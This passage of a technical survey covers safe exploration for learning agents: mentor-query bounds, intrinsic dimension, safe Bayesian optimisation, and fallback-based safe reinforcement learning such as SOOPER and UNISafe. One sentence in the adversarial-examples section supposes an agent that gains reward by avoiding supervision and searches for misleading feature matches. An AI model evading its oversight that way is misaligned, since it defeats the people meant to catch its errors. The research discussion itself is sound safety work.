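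Both methods work best for a short list of known dangers, such as drug build-up in patients with weak kidneys. Cohen and Hutter's theorem is attractive because it covers events that nobody has listed. If a designer spreads 1% of the training data evenly over a million possible warnings, each warning gets one hundred-millionth of the data, and the bound for the whole set is again an average, so it can hold despite a failure on any one of them.

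Li and Teng's other proposal doesn't need a list. It raises each sequence's log loss to a power p of at least 2, which penalises large failures more heavily. The part of the error bound that depends on η grows like (η/w)^(1/p), plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Here η measures the excess of the new loss, so the figures aren't directly comparable. With η = 0.001 and p = 2, the part that depends on η is about 46 for a world as unlikely as μ_E and about 47,000 for a warning that takes 20 more bits to describe.

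## Whether real problems have few enough dimensions

A similarity-based learner must also approximate. It can describe each state with fewer numbers, or rely on the states it encounters varying in fewer ways than their description allows.

The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of directions in which the states that actually occur can vary. If five underlying factors determine all 1,000 measurements in a patient record, the records lie on a curved five-dimensional sheet inside the 1,000-dimensional space. Covering that sheet with balls of radius ε takes about C(1/ε)^5 balls instead of (1/ε)^1000, where C depends on the sheet's size and shape.

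The mentor bounds depend on how many states can lie more than ε apart, so k can replace n. To ask the mentor on only 10% of its steps, Plaut and colleagues' agent then needs about 10^12 steps for k = 5, compared with 10^2002 for n = 1,000. A million copies of the dosing program that shared the answers they received and each made one decision per second would complete 10^12 steps in 12 days. But they would still make a hundred billion queries, more than any staff of physicians could answer.

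The agent can keep measuring distances between full records without finding the sheet, and it will meet fewer unfamiliar records. But it needs a rough idea of k, which determines both ε and the rate of random queries. If it used the settings for n = 1,000, random queries alone would take up 98.6% of the 10^12 steps.

Real records also lie only approximately on a sheet. For k = 5 and 10^12 steps, ε is 0.01. If each of the 1,000 measurements has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, two records of the same patient in the same condition would typically lie about 0.045 apart, so the agent would treat almost everyone as unfamiliar. The smaller exponent applies only at distances larger than the noise, but the guarantee requires ε to shrink towards zero as the horizon grows.

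### What measurements have found

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. If points are spread evenly over a k-dimensional sheet, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of points inside it by 2^k. A point's second-nearest neighbour is therefore typically about 22% farther away than its nearest in five dimensions, but only 2.5% farther in forty.

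In 2021, Pope and colleagues applied estimates of this kind to standard image collections. Each ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, but they estimated an intrinsic dimension of between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. For MNIST, whose handwritten digits consist of 784 numbers each, they estimated between 7 and 13. Even with these lower dimensions, reaching a 10% query rate under the mentor bounds would still take too long, between 10^16 and 10^28 steps for the digits and between 10^54 and 10^88 for the photographs. The true dimensions may also be higher, since such methods tend to underestimate when the dimension is high and data are limited.

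Trained networks compress images further. Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that in image classifiers, the intrinsic dimension of the internal representation rises over the early layers and then falls. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. A classifier can reduce the dimension by discarding differences that don't affect the label. An agent that reuses the classifier's features has to assume that none of the discarded differences matters for safety.

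### Tuning machines with many settings

Engineers who tune machines have had the most practical success with problems that have many dimensions. They often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. Their problem is easier than the mentor problem in one respect, because the program chooses which settings to try and can stay close to ones that work, whereas a dosing program has to treat whoever arrives.

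SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, which makes it hard to use with more than about three settings. SafeLineBO, introduced by Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoids the full grid by searching one line at a time. It picks a direction through the best point found so far, runs SafeOpt along that line, moves to the best point on it and picks a new direction. Forty settings with ten levels each make a grid of 10^40 points, while a line might need a few hundred. SafeOpt's guarantee covers every line, so the safety proof applies to any number of settings if SafeOpt's assumptions about the kernel and its norm hold.

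Finding the best setting can still take exponentially long. With random directions, the remaining error after K lines shrinks roughly like K^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of directions in which performance varies at all. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100 lines for d = 5 and 3 × 10^19 for d = 40. Progress is much faster near a good solution, where search time grows only polynomially with the number of settings. The search can also get stuck. For example, if the safe settings form a U, there may be no safe straight line from one arm to the best setting on the other.

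Kirschner and colleagues used line searches to tune up to 40 settings of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produces X-ray pulses. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the experts' previous setting. In a direct comparison with the unconstrained version, the safe version kept the energy above the required minimum. The monitors that detect lost electrons were out of use, so the test mainly covered the risk of a drop in pulse energy, which operators can correct.

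Most methods for high-dimensional problems impose some structure on the function or on the search, as *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) notes. An additive kernel, for instance, assumes that the safety score is a sum of simpler functions:

g(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_n(x_n).

With twenty measurements at ten levels each, an additive model has about 200 values to learn instead of 10^20. SafeOpt's theorem can accommodate an additive kernel, but only by assuming that the true safety score is additive. That assumption fails for two drugs that are each harmless alone but deadly together. An additive model fitted to data from patients who took one drug or the other, but not both, would predict that the combination is safe.

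A program can also learn from data how to compress many settings into a few features. Moriconi, Deisenroth and Kumar (2019), in *High-dimensional Bayesian optimization using low-dimensional feature spaces*, train a neural network to do this and fit a Gaussian process to the features. A second Gaussian process maps promising features back to settings the program can try. The network learns the features together with the predictions, so the features help predict performance. The method doesn't address safety during the search.

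Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) combine compression with a safety constraint in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*. They prove that if the compression preserves all distances, a probability of safety calculated from the compressed description also holds for the original settings. No map can preserve every distance in a 3,575-dimensional space while reducing its dimension, so this condition can be met only for settings that already lie in a lower-dimensional region. In practice, Wei and colleagues use either principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, or a network trained to preserve distances approximately.

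Their guarantee, that each trial is safe with at least some chosen probability α, is also much weaker than SafeOpt's. Much of the algorithm's speed comes from an optimistic rule, which allows a setting if the upper end of its estimated range is safe. That rule is valid only for α below one half. For a higher α, the algorithm has to use the lower end, as SafeOpt does.

The measured results were better than this guarantee. On artificial functions with 1,000 inputs, where only 40 directions in the input space affected the output, 81% of the algorithm's trials were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for its rivals. SafeOpt couldn't expand its safe region. In a simulation of a hand rotating a bottle, the controller had 3,575 parameters, which Wei and colleagues reduced to 325 by grouping 55 muscles into 5 patterns of activity.

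They also adjusted an electrode array in the spinal cord of a paraplegic patient over 504 trials in a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three trials were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or injury. If unsafe trials were fatal, a system with that failure rate would survive 504 trials only about 5% of the time. Clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range of settings, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method might make more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

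### Why simple optimisers do so well

Ordinary Gaussian processes now work well on problems with thousands of dimensions, even though classical theory predicts that regret grows exponentially with dimension. The main change was to make the kernel's length scale grow in proportion to √n, where n is the number of dimensions. Two random points in a unit cube lie about √(n/6) apart, so with a length scale of √n, the squared-exponential kernel gives them a similarity of about 0.92 in any number of dimensions. The model therefore predicts similar performance even at distant points.

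In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) simplified the model further by mapping the settings onto a sphere and using a linear kernel. This matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (November 2026) compared leading methods on six problems with up to 6,392 dimensions, mostly with 1,000 trials per run. They concluded that there is no compelling evidence that more complex models beat a well-implemented Gaussian process.

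Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many earlier failures to poor initial length scales, which left the fitting procedure with almost no gradient to follow. They also find that methods that search locally are better suited to such problems, which helps explain why these programs need so few trials. A thousand trials can't determine the slope in each of 6,392 directions, so the programs can't be learning the whole function, but they only have to find improvements.

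None of these comparisons included a safety constraint. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, an optimiser wastes a trial, but a program that relied on it to certify doses could kill a patient. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* goes further and uses one length scale for every input when data are scarce. In a dosing program with 1,000 measurements as inputs, kidney function would count no more than any of the other 999.

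### Records as a substitute for queries

Plaut and colleagues suggest replacing queries with recorded data, which is more realistic when the intrinsic dimension is low. A record of a patient's measurements and the physician's decision can serve as a query that the physician has already answered. With ε = 0.1, covering a five-dimensional sheet takes about 100,000 well-spread records, which a large hospital might have.

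Records can also train the default learner. In the earlier example with one measurement, 101 possible rules and a hundred million patients, a million random queries kept mistakes to about 600. A million records would do almost as well. If a rule fits all of them, we can be 99% confident that it errs on at most about nine patients in a million, or roughly 900 in total. This assumes future patients come from the same population as past ones.

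However, a hospital has the most records for common cases, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A condition that affects one patient in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million records. An agent that follows the threshold rule can ask the mentor when such a patient arrives, so records work better as a supplement to the mentor than as a replacement.

Records can also mislead the agent, since they may come from physicians who disagreed, or who acted on something they noticed but didn't write down.

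### Dangers outside the data

Intrinsic dimension describes the states in a data set, but a catastrophe may well happen in a state unlike any of them. Kidney function hardly varied among the 400 healthy adults, so a compression based on their records would drop it and hide the danger to the patient with weak kidneys. If the dosing program compares full records instead, that patient's record is far from all of theirs, and the program asks for help.

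It is therefore safer to leave the states uncompressed and rely on their low dimension to reduce the number of queries. This can work when the states are lists of well-chosen measurements, but it is much harder with images. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can change most of its numbers without changing what it shows, so an agent that compared raw pixels would ask about almost every image. Such an agent needs learned features, but these can be nearly identical for scenes that are actually different.

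Adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, show how serious that mistake can be. In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Sabour and colleagues showed in 2016 that a similarly small change can make a network's internal representation of one image closely match that of a completely different image. An agent that measured distance between such representations could find a close match for a state unlike anything it had seen. Such cases may rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can search for them, and so can an agent that gains reward by avoiding supervision.

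One possible defence is to train features that keep any two states at least c times as far apart as they were originally, for some fixed c > 0. Dangerous and safe states that are far apart then stay apart. But such features can't reduce the dimension either. Suppose N balls of radius ε cover all the features. States whose features lie in the same ball are at most 2ε/c apart, so N groups of that size cover all the original states. If covering the original states takes exponentially many groups, N must be exponentially large too.

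A compression that avoids exponential growth with dimension must therefore map some distant states close together. This is safe only if the differences it removes don't affect the danger, and measuring intrinsic dimension can't establish that.

### Guessing how quickly danger can change

Even with a reliable distance, the operators of Plaut and colleagues' agent need to know the constant L to calculate how safe it is. In the example with 600 mistakes, the limit on the total added risk is 3% if L is 0.5. If L is really 50, the limit is 300%, which guarantees nothing. Restoring the 3% limit would require an ε one hundred times smaller, which allows up to 100^k times as many unfamiliar states, or ten billion times as many for k = 5.

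SafeOpt and related algorithms use such constants directly to decide what is safe. The proven margin around a Gaussian process's prediction depends on the safety function's norm, which designers rarely know. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a guessed margin instead, often two standard deviations. They tested three margins, running SafeOpt 10,000 times with each on an artificial one-dimensional function.

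| Margin | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Proven margin, with the true norm | 0 |
| Proven margin, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |

The proven margin was supposed to allow failures in at most 1% of runs, but 13% failed when the norm was set to 2.5 and its true value was 10. If the norm is set very high, the program may be unable to certify anything new. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a limit on the norm from what they usually know about a system.

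The practice has been slow to change. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 hardware studies in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* and found that most practical applications of safe optimisation use a fixed margin of two or three standard deviations. They mention one project in which the wrong kernel settings led to safety violations. Recent theory also relies on prior knowledge. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that each trial is safe with high probability, but it assumes, among other things, that some safe settings are already known.

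Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which does not need the norm. It uses a limit E on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant L for the safety score. After measuring a score y at one setting, it certifies any other setting for which

y − E − L × (distance to the measured setting) ≥ h,

where h is the lowest safe score. If y is 0.30 above h, E is 0.05 and L is 0.5, every setting within 0.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to try next, so errors in it can't cause an unsafe trial. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not just probable. There is no matching proof that the algorithm will find good settings, although it did well in experiments.

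L is easier to interpret than a kernel norm because it limits how steeply the score can change. But if the true L in this example were 5, only settings within 0.05 would be guaranteed safe. The program can't first estimate L by experiment, because those experiments would already have to be safe. Physical knowledge or a detailed simulation may provide an upper limit on L, though Stenger and colleagues say finding one is not trivial.

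For some harms, no finite L exists. A cable may hold until the load passes its limit and then snap, so if the state includes only the load, two almost identical states can have completely different outcomes.

### Whether some suitable distance is enough

Plaut and colleagues reply that similarity only has to hold in some encoding of the state, and that the agent never needs to see this encoding. A suitable encoding would place a load just below the cable's limit far from a load just above it.

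Such an encoding exists. For instance, we could place two states at the same point if the mentor would take the same action in both, and one unit apart otherwise. Local generalization then holds with L = 1, however abrupt the harm, and if there are two possible actions, two neighbourhoods cover every state. But calculating this distance requires already knowing what the mentor would do in every state.

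We could instead place every pair of different states one unit apart. This also satisfies local generalization with L = 1 and requires no knowledge of the mentor, but the agent would have to ask the mentor in every new state. A useful distance must fall between these two extremes. The more queries it saves, the more closely it must already match the differences that matter to the mentor. The dimensional barrier may therefore reappear when we try to learn the distance.

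Plaut and colleagues argue that recognising unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding, but existing detectors make many mistakes. In 2022, Sun and colleagues tested one of the most direct methods, which measures how far a new image's features are from those of nearby training images. In tests based on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best version accepted 38% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 63% for an earlier distance-based method.

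Both kinds of error would matter to an agent with a mentor. If it wrongly flags 5% of familiar states, it asks for help on about 5% of its steps forever, so the number of queries grows linearly with time. If it misses 38% of unfamiliar states, it acts alone in those states, even though the rule is meant to make it ask. Changing the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. These tests also average over whole collections of images, so they give little information about the rare state in which a mistake is fatal.

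Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Learning becomes possible under extra conditions, but these may not hold in practice.

A fixed distance measure on full records avoids part of this problem, because the agent can treat any state far from every earlier query as unfamiliar without having to learn what unfamiliar states look like. But harmless differences also add to the distance, so the agent will ask rarely only if someone has already chosen measurements that leave out most of those differences.

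## Tested systems that combine learned models with a safe fallback

Engineers who build learning robots usually accept that they can neither compute an exact posterior nor cover the state space with queries. They approximate instead, training neural networks to predict what will happen and to learn which states are similar. They also weaken the safety goal from avoiding every catastrophe to keeping the robot's expected harm within a set limit while it learns.

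Most of these systems train several networks to predict the result of each action, and use the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The system forecasts how much harm a plan will do, and raises that forecast where the predictions differ. If the forecast exceeds a set limit, a simpler policy that the designers already trust takes over. This fallback does the mentor's job, but because it is a program, the system can use it constantly without taking up anyone's time.

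### A pendulum that never fell

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind with a proof of safety. In its example, a weak motor must keep a pole upright and can't bring it back if it leans too far. The program starts with a rough physical model and a controller that works near the upright position, and a Gaussian process learns the errors in the physical model.

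The safety check uses a Lyapunov function, v, which is similar to energy in that it is zero when the pole is upright and still, and positive otherwise. If every step from the region where v is below some level reduces v, the pole can never leave that region. The program can't predict exactly where a step leads, so it uses the highest v within the Gaussian process's margin of error. It checks a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to allow for the gaps between them. Then it tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that still keep the pole inside the region. The region grows as the program learns.

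In simulation, the program used 50 measurements to improve a small neural-network controller and enlarge the safe region, and the pole never fell. But the experiment used a margin of about two standard deviations instead of the larger one the proof requires, so the check is reliable for each state separately but not for all states together. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the state dimension.

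### Switching before the budget runs out

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do without the grid. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a cautious fallback policy, which comes from a simulator or from recorded data, and a learning policy that tries to earn more reward. Before each action a_t, SOOPER calculates

(discounted cost so far) + γ^t × Q(s_t, a_t)

and allows the action only if the total is below the budget d. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action and then following the fallback:

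Q(s, a) = expected sum over future steps k of γ^k × (cost + λ × uncertainty).

The learning policy therefore keeps control only while the fallback could still finish within the budget.

For example, the dosing program might treat one patient for several weeks, with half doses as its fallback and a limit of 10 hours in total during which the drug level is too high. So far there have been 4 such hours. For a full dose now and half doses afterwards, the networks predict 3 more, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2. Ignoring discounting, the total is 9, so the program gives the full dose. If the networks disagreed more and the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the program would give a half dose.

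SOOPER trains the learning policy on imagined episodes inside its own model. Each episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would go on to collect. This teaches the policy to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect useful data.

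### What the theorem promises

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The main assumption is that the model is calibrated, meaning that for every state, action and episode, the true dynamics differ from the model's average prediction by at most β times its stated uncertainty. A Gaussian process meets this condition if the true dynamics have a norm below a known limit B. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise and known Lipschitz constants.

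The fallback's cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. A fallback of half doses might fail this test for a patient who has already had an overdose and should get nothing.

The λ in the theorem is very large. It equals

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × β/σ,

where m is the number of state coordinates, σ is the size of the noise and C is at least the highest possible cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 10, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 8,200. An uncertainty of just 0.00012 then adds as much to the forecast as the worst possible step. Unless the model were almost perfect, the fallback would be in control nearly all the time. Wendl and colleagues compared several values of λ on one task and found that higher values made it more reliable that costs stayed within the budget, while lower ones earned more reward.

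They also prove that total regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ is the information gain. For the Matérn kernels described earlier, this bound is sublinear in N only if the smoothness ν is more than three times the number of state and action coordinates, so the dimensional barrier remains in the theory.

A budget on expected discounted cost gives weak protection when the harm is fatal. If a death has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the theorem allows about a 1% chance of death early in each episode, or about a 63% chance of at least one death over 100 episodes. Discounting weakens the protection further for later deaths. With γ = 0.99, a death at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy certain to kill the patient at that step would be within the budget.

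### What SOOPER achieved

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and measure uncertainty by the spread of the networks' predictions. Such an ensemble is not guaranteed to be calibrated, but they report that its uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice.

The SOOPER experiments covered five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. The fallback policy had been trained under somewhat different physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. The baselines included SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods, CRPO and primal-dual optimisation, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All of them started from the same policy as SOOPER.

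SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward matched or beat that of every competing method that stayed within the budget. Each measurement was an undiscounted average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes could still have exceeded the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget on a version of the cart task that gave it only small greyscale images, and came close to the best possible reward.

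The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little. Over five training runs, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward, and the average penalty stayed within the set limit. In a second version, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, or about ten minutes, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

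Every episode began with a reset, so none of these tests included a trap that lasted beyond one episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with limiting the probability of reaching particular states.

### ActSafe and the cost of getting started

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm from the same research group, chooses a whole policy before each episode and has no fallback that can step in during the episode. It considers only policies whose expected total cost is within the budget under every plausible model. At first it chooses policies that lead to the most uncertain states, so that it can certify more policies as safe, and later it switches to earning reward.

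The proof relies on a kernel and on a set of policies already known to be safe. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes contains the factor T^6, where T is the number of steps per episode. For episodes of 1,000 steps, that factor is 10^18.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, but a version that relied on the average prediction did. For tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks and treated the size of the uncertainty penalty as a tunable setting.

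In the main image tasks, a simulated robot moves around hazards, and the limit on safety violations is 25 units per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe exceeded this limit much less than three other methods, but earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions where rewards were rare, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

These results don't count the first 200,000 of 5 million training steps, in which the robot collected data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues explain that a network with random initial weights can't keep a robot safe without some prior knowledge, so someone has to make its first mistakes harmless. They suggest that the early data could come from a supervised setting, and they also tried learning in a simulator first.

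### Robots that see through cameras

Later systems use images to learn both a forecast and a fallback. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which compresses camera images into a short learned description and predicts how that description will change. UNISafe uses an ensemble of models to measure how unfamiliar each transition is. It treats very unfamiliar transitions as failures and trains its fallback to avoid them as well as known failures.

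In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| System | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

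UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. It also reduced failures when a real robot arm replayed 50 Jenga moves that had brought down the tower.

UNISafe has no kernel theorem, and its only statistical guarantee concerns the threshold for calling a transition unfamiliar, which Seo and colleagues set with held-out data. The guarantee limits how often UNISafe raises a false alarm about familiar transitions, but not how often it misses a dangerous one. In a test with a simulated car whose training runs had never entered the forbidden area, UNISafe judged about 5% of unsafe states to be safe. Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers one component, not the whole system.

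### When all the networks are wrong together

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained networks on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The dosing program would have the same problem if a new batch of the drug were 1.5 times as strong.

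Designers can use an ensemble's errors on held-out data to correct its stated uncertainty, but those data come from situations the system has already met. Calibration remains an assumption in unvisited states, where an agent facing traps needs it most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because a planner can favour the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

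Cao and Bansal's remedy compares the system's predictions with what it observes at each step. When recent errors are larger, the system allows for a wider range of outcomes, and it evaluates safety by the worst of them. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately and the fallback steered the car away in time.

They also tested it on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Over 480 runs, they replayed good and bad throws under three conditions with four filters. When the camera images were delayed, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as their system.

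Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error falls outside the system's range. With the settings for the real arm, in at least 75% of runs the error falls outside that range on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This bound assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the fallback's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal claim no formal guarantee of safety. Their method becomes more cautious only after an error has occurred, so it helps only if the first error is survivable.

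### What a clean test record can establish

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This is 5% when p is about 3/N, since ln 0.05 is about −3. So after N runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N (the rule of three). For 1,000 runs, that bound is 0.3%.

A hospital that will treat 10,000 patients and wants a total risk of at most 1% needs a failure rate of at most one in a million per patient. Establishing that rate by testing would take three million runs without a failure, 300 times the number of patients it plans to treat.

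The tests described here are far smaller. Cao and Bansal ran 20 replays for each condition, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%. Wendl and colleagues repeated each experiment with five training runs. If a run's safety depends on chance events early in training, five safe runs are compatible with up to 45% of runs being unsafe, however many episodes each one contains.

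A simulator can supply millions of runs, but they only bound the failure rate inside the simulator. If it leaves out kidney function, testing on three million virtual patients doesn't show whether the system is safe for a patient with weak kidneys. If the system keeps learning, each update also produces a new policy that the earlier runs didn't test.

### What each system spends

None of these systems asks a person for help while it operates. The costs come earlier, in data, simulators and examples of failure.

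| System | Needed beforehand | Further learning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Rough physical model, controller that works near the goal | 50 measurements | Grid that grows exponentially with dimension |
| ActSafe with images | 200,000 steps with no safety penalty | 4.8 million steps | Training an ensemble of networks |
| SOOPER | Fallback from a simulator, 2 million simulated steps or 25,000 real ones | 200 episodes in one navigation task | About as fast as similar methods |
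| UNISafe, Jenga | 720 real attempts, 90 of them failures | None | 17 milliseconds per decision in Cao and Bansal's tests |
| Cao and Bansal, tomato | 500 throws under human control, 150 of them failures | Adjusts its error range | 40 milliseconds per decision |

Needing failures like those in the table as training data is a serious limitation. A laboratory can knock over more than 90 Jenga towers to train a network to recognize a collapse, but a hospital can't let patients die of overdoses to gather similar data. When harm is irreversible, designers have to rely on simulated failures or treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

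### The case for accepting a weaker promise

The designers reply that a tested fallback is better than a guarantee for an exact algorithm that nobody can run. Wendl and colleagues point out that methods with proofs often can't handle complex tasks, while those that can usually aren't safe during learning. A filter that needs 40 milliseconds per decision can control a robot, whereas the exact pessimistic planner described earlier could need 10^396 seconds. In this view, designers can still use the theorems to identify which parts a system needs, such as the penalty for uncertainty, and then run experiments to check whether the approximate version works.

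This argument is strongest when the risky policy would run anyway. If a robot already drops the block in 41% of attempts, a filter that reduces this to 20% is an improvement even without a proof.

The case for learning is weaker for a system like SOOPER, whose fallback is assumed to be safe. Its operators could use the fallback all the time, so learning increases reward but not safety. Learning doubled the reward on the race car, where an error could damage only a toy. A hospital whose half-dose policy already keeps patients alive would have to decide whether better treatment justifies a risk of death. Even 1,000 trials without a death could only show that this risk is below 0.3% per patient.
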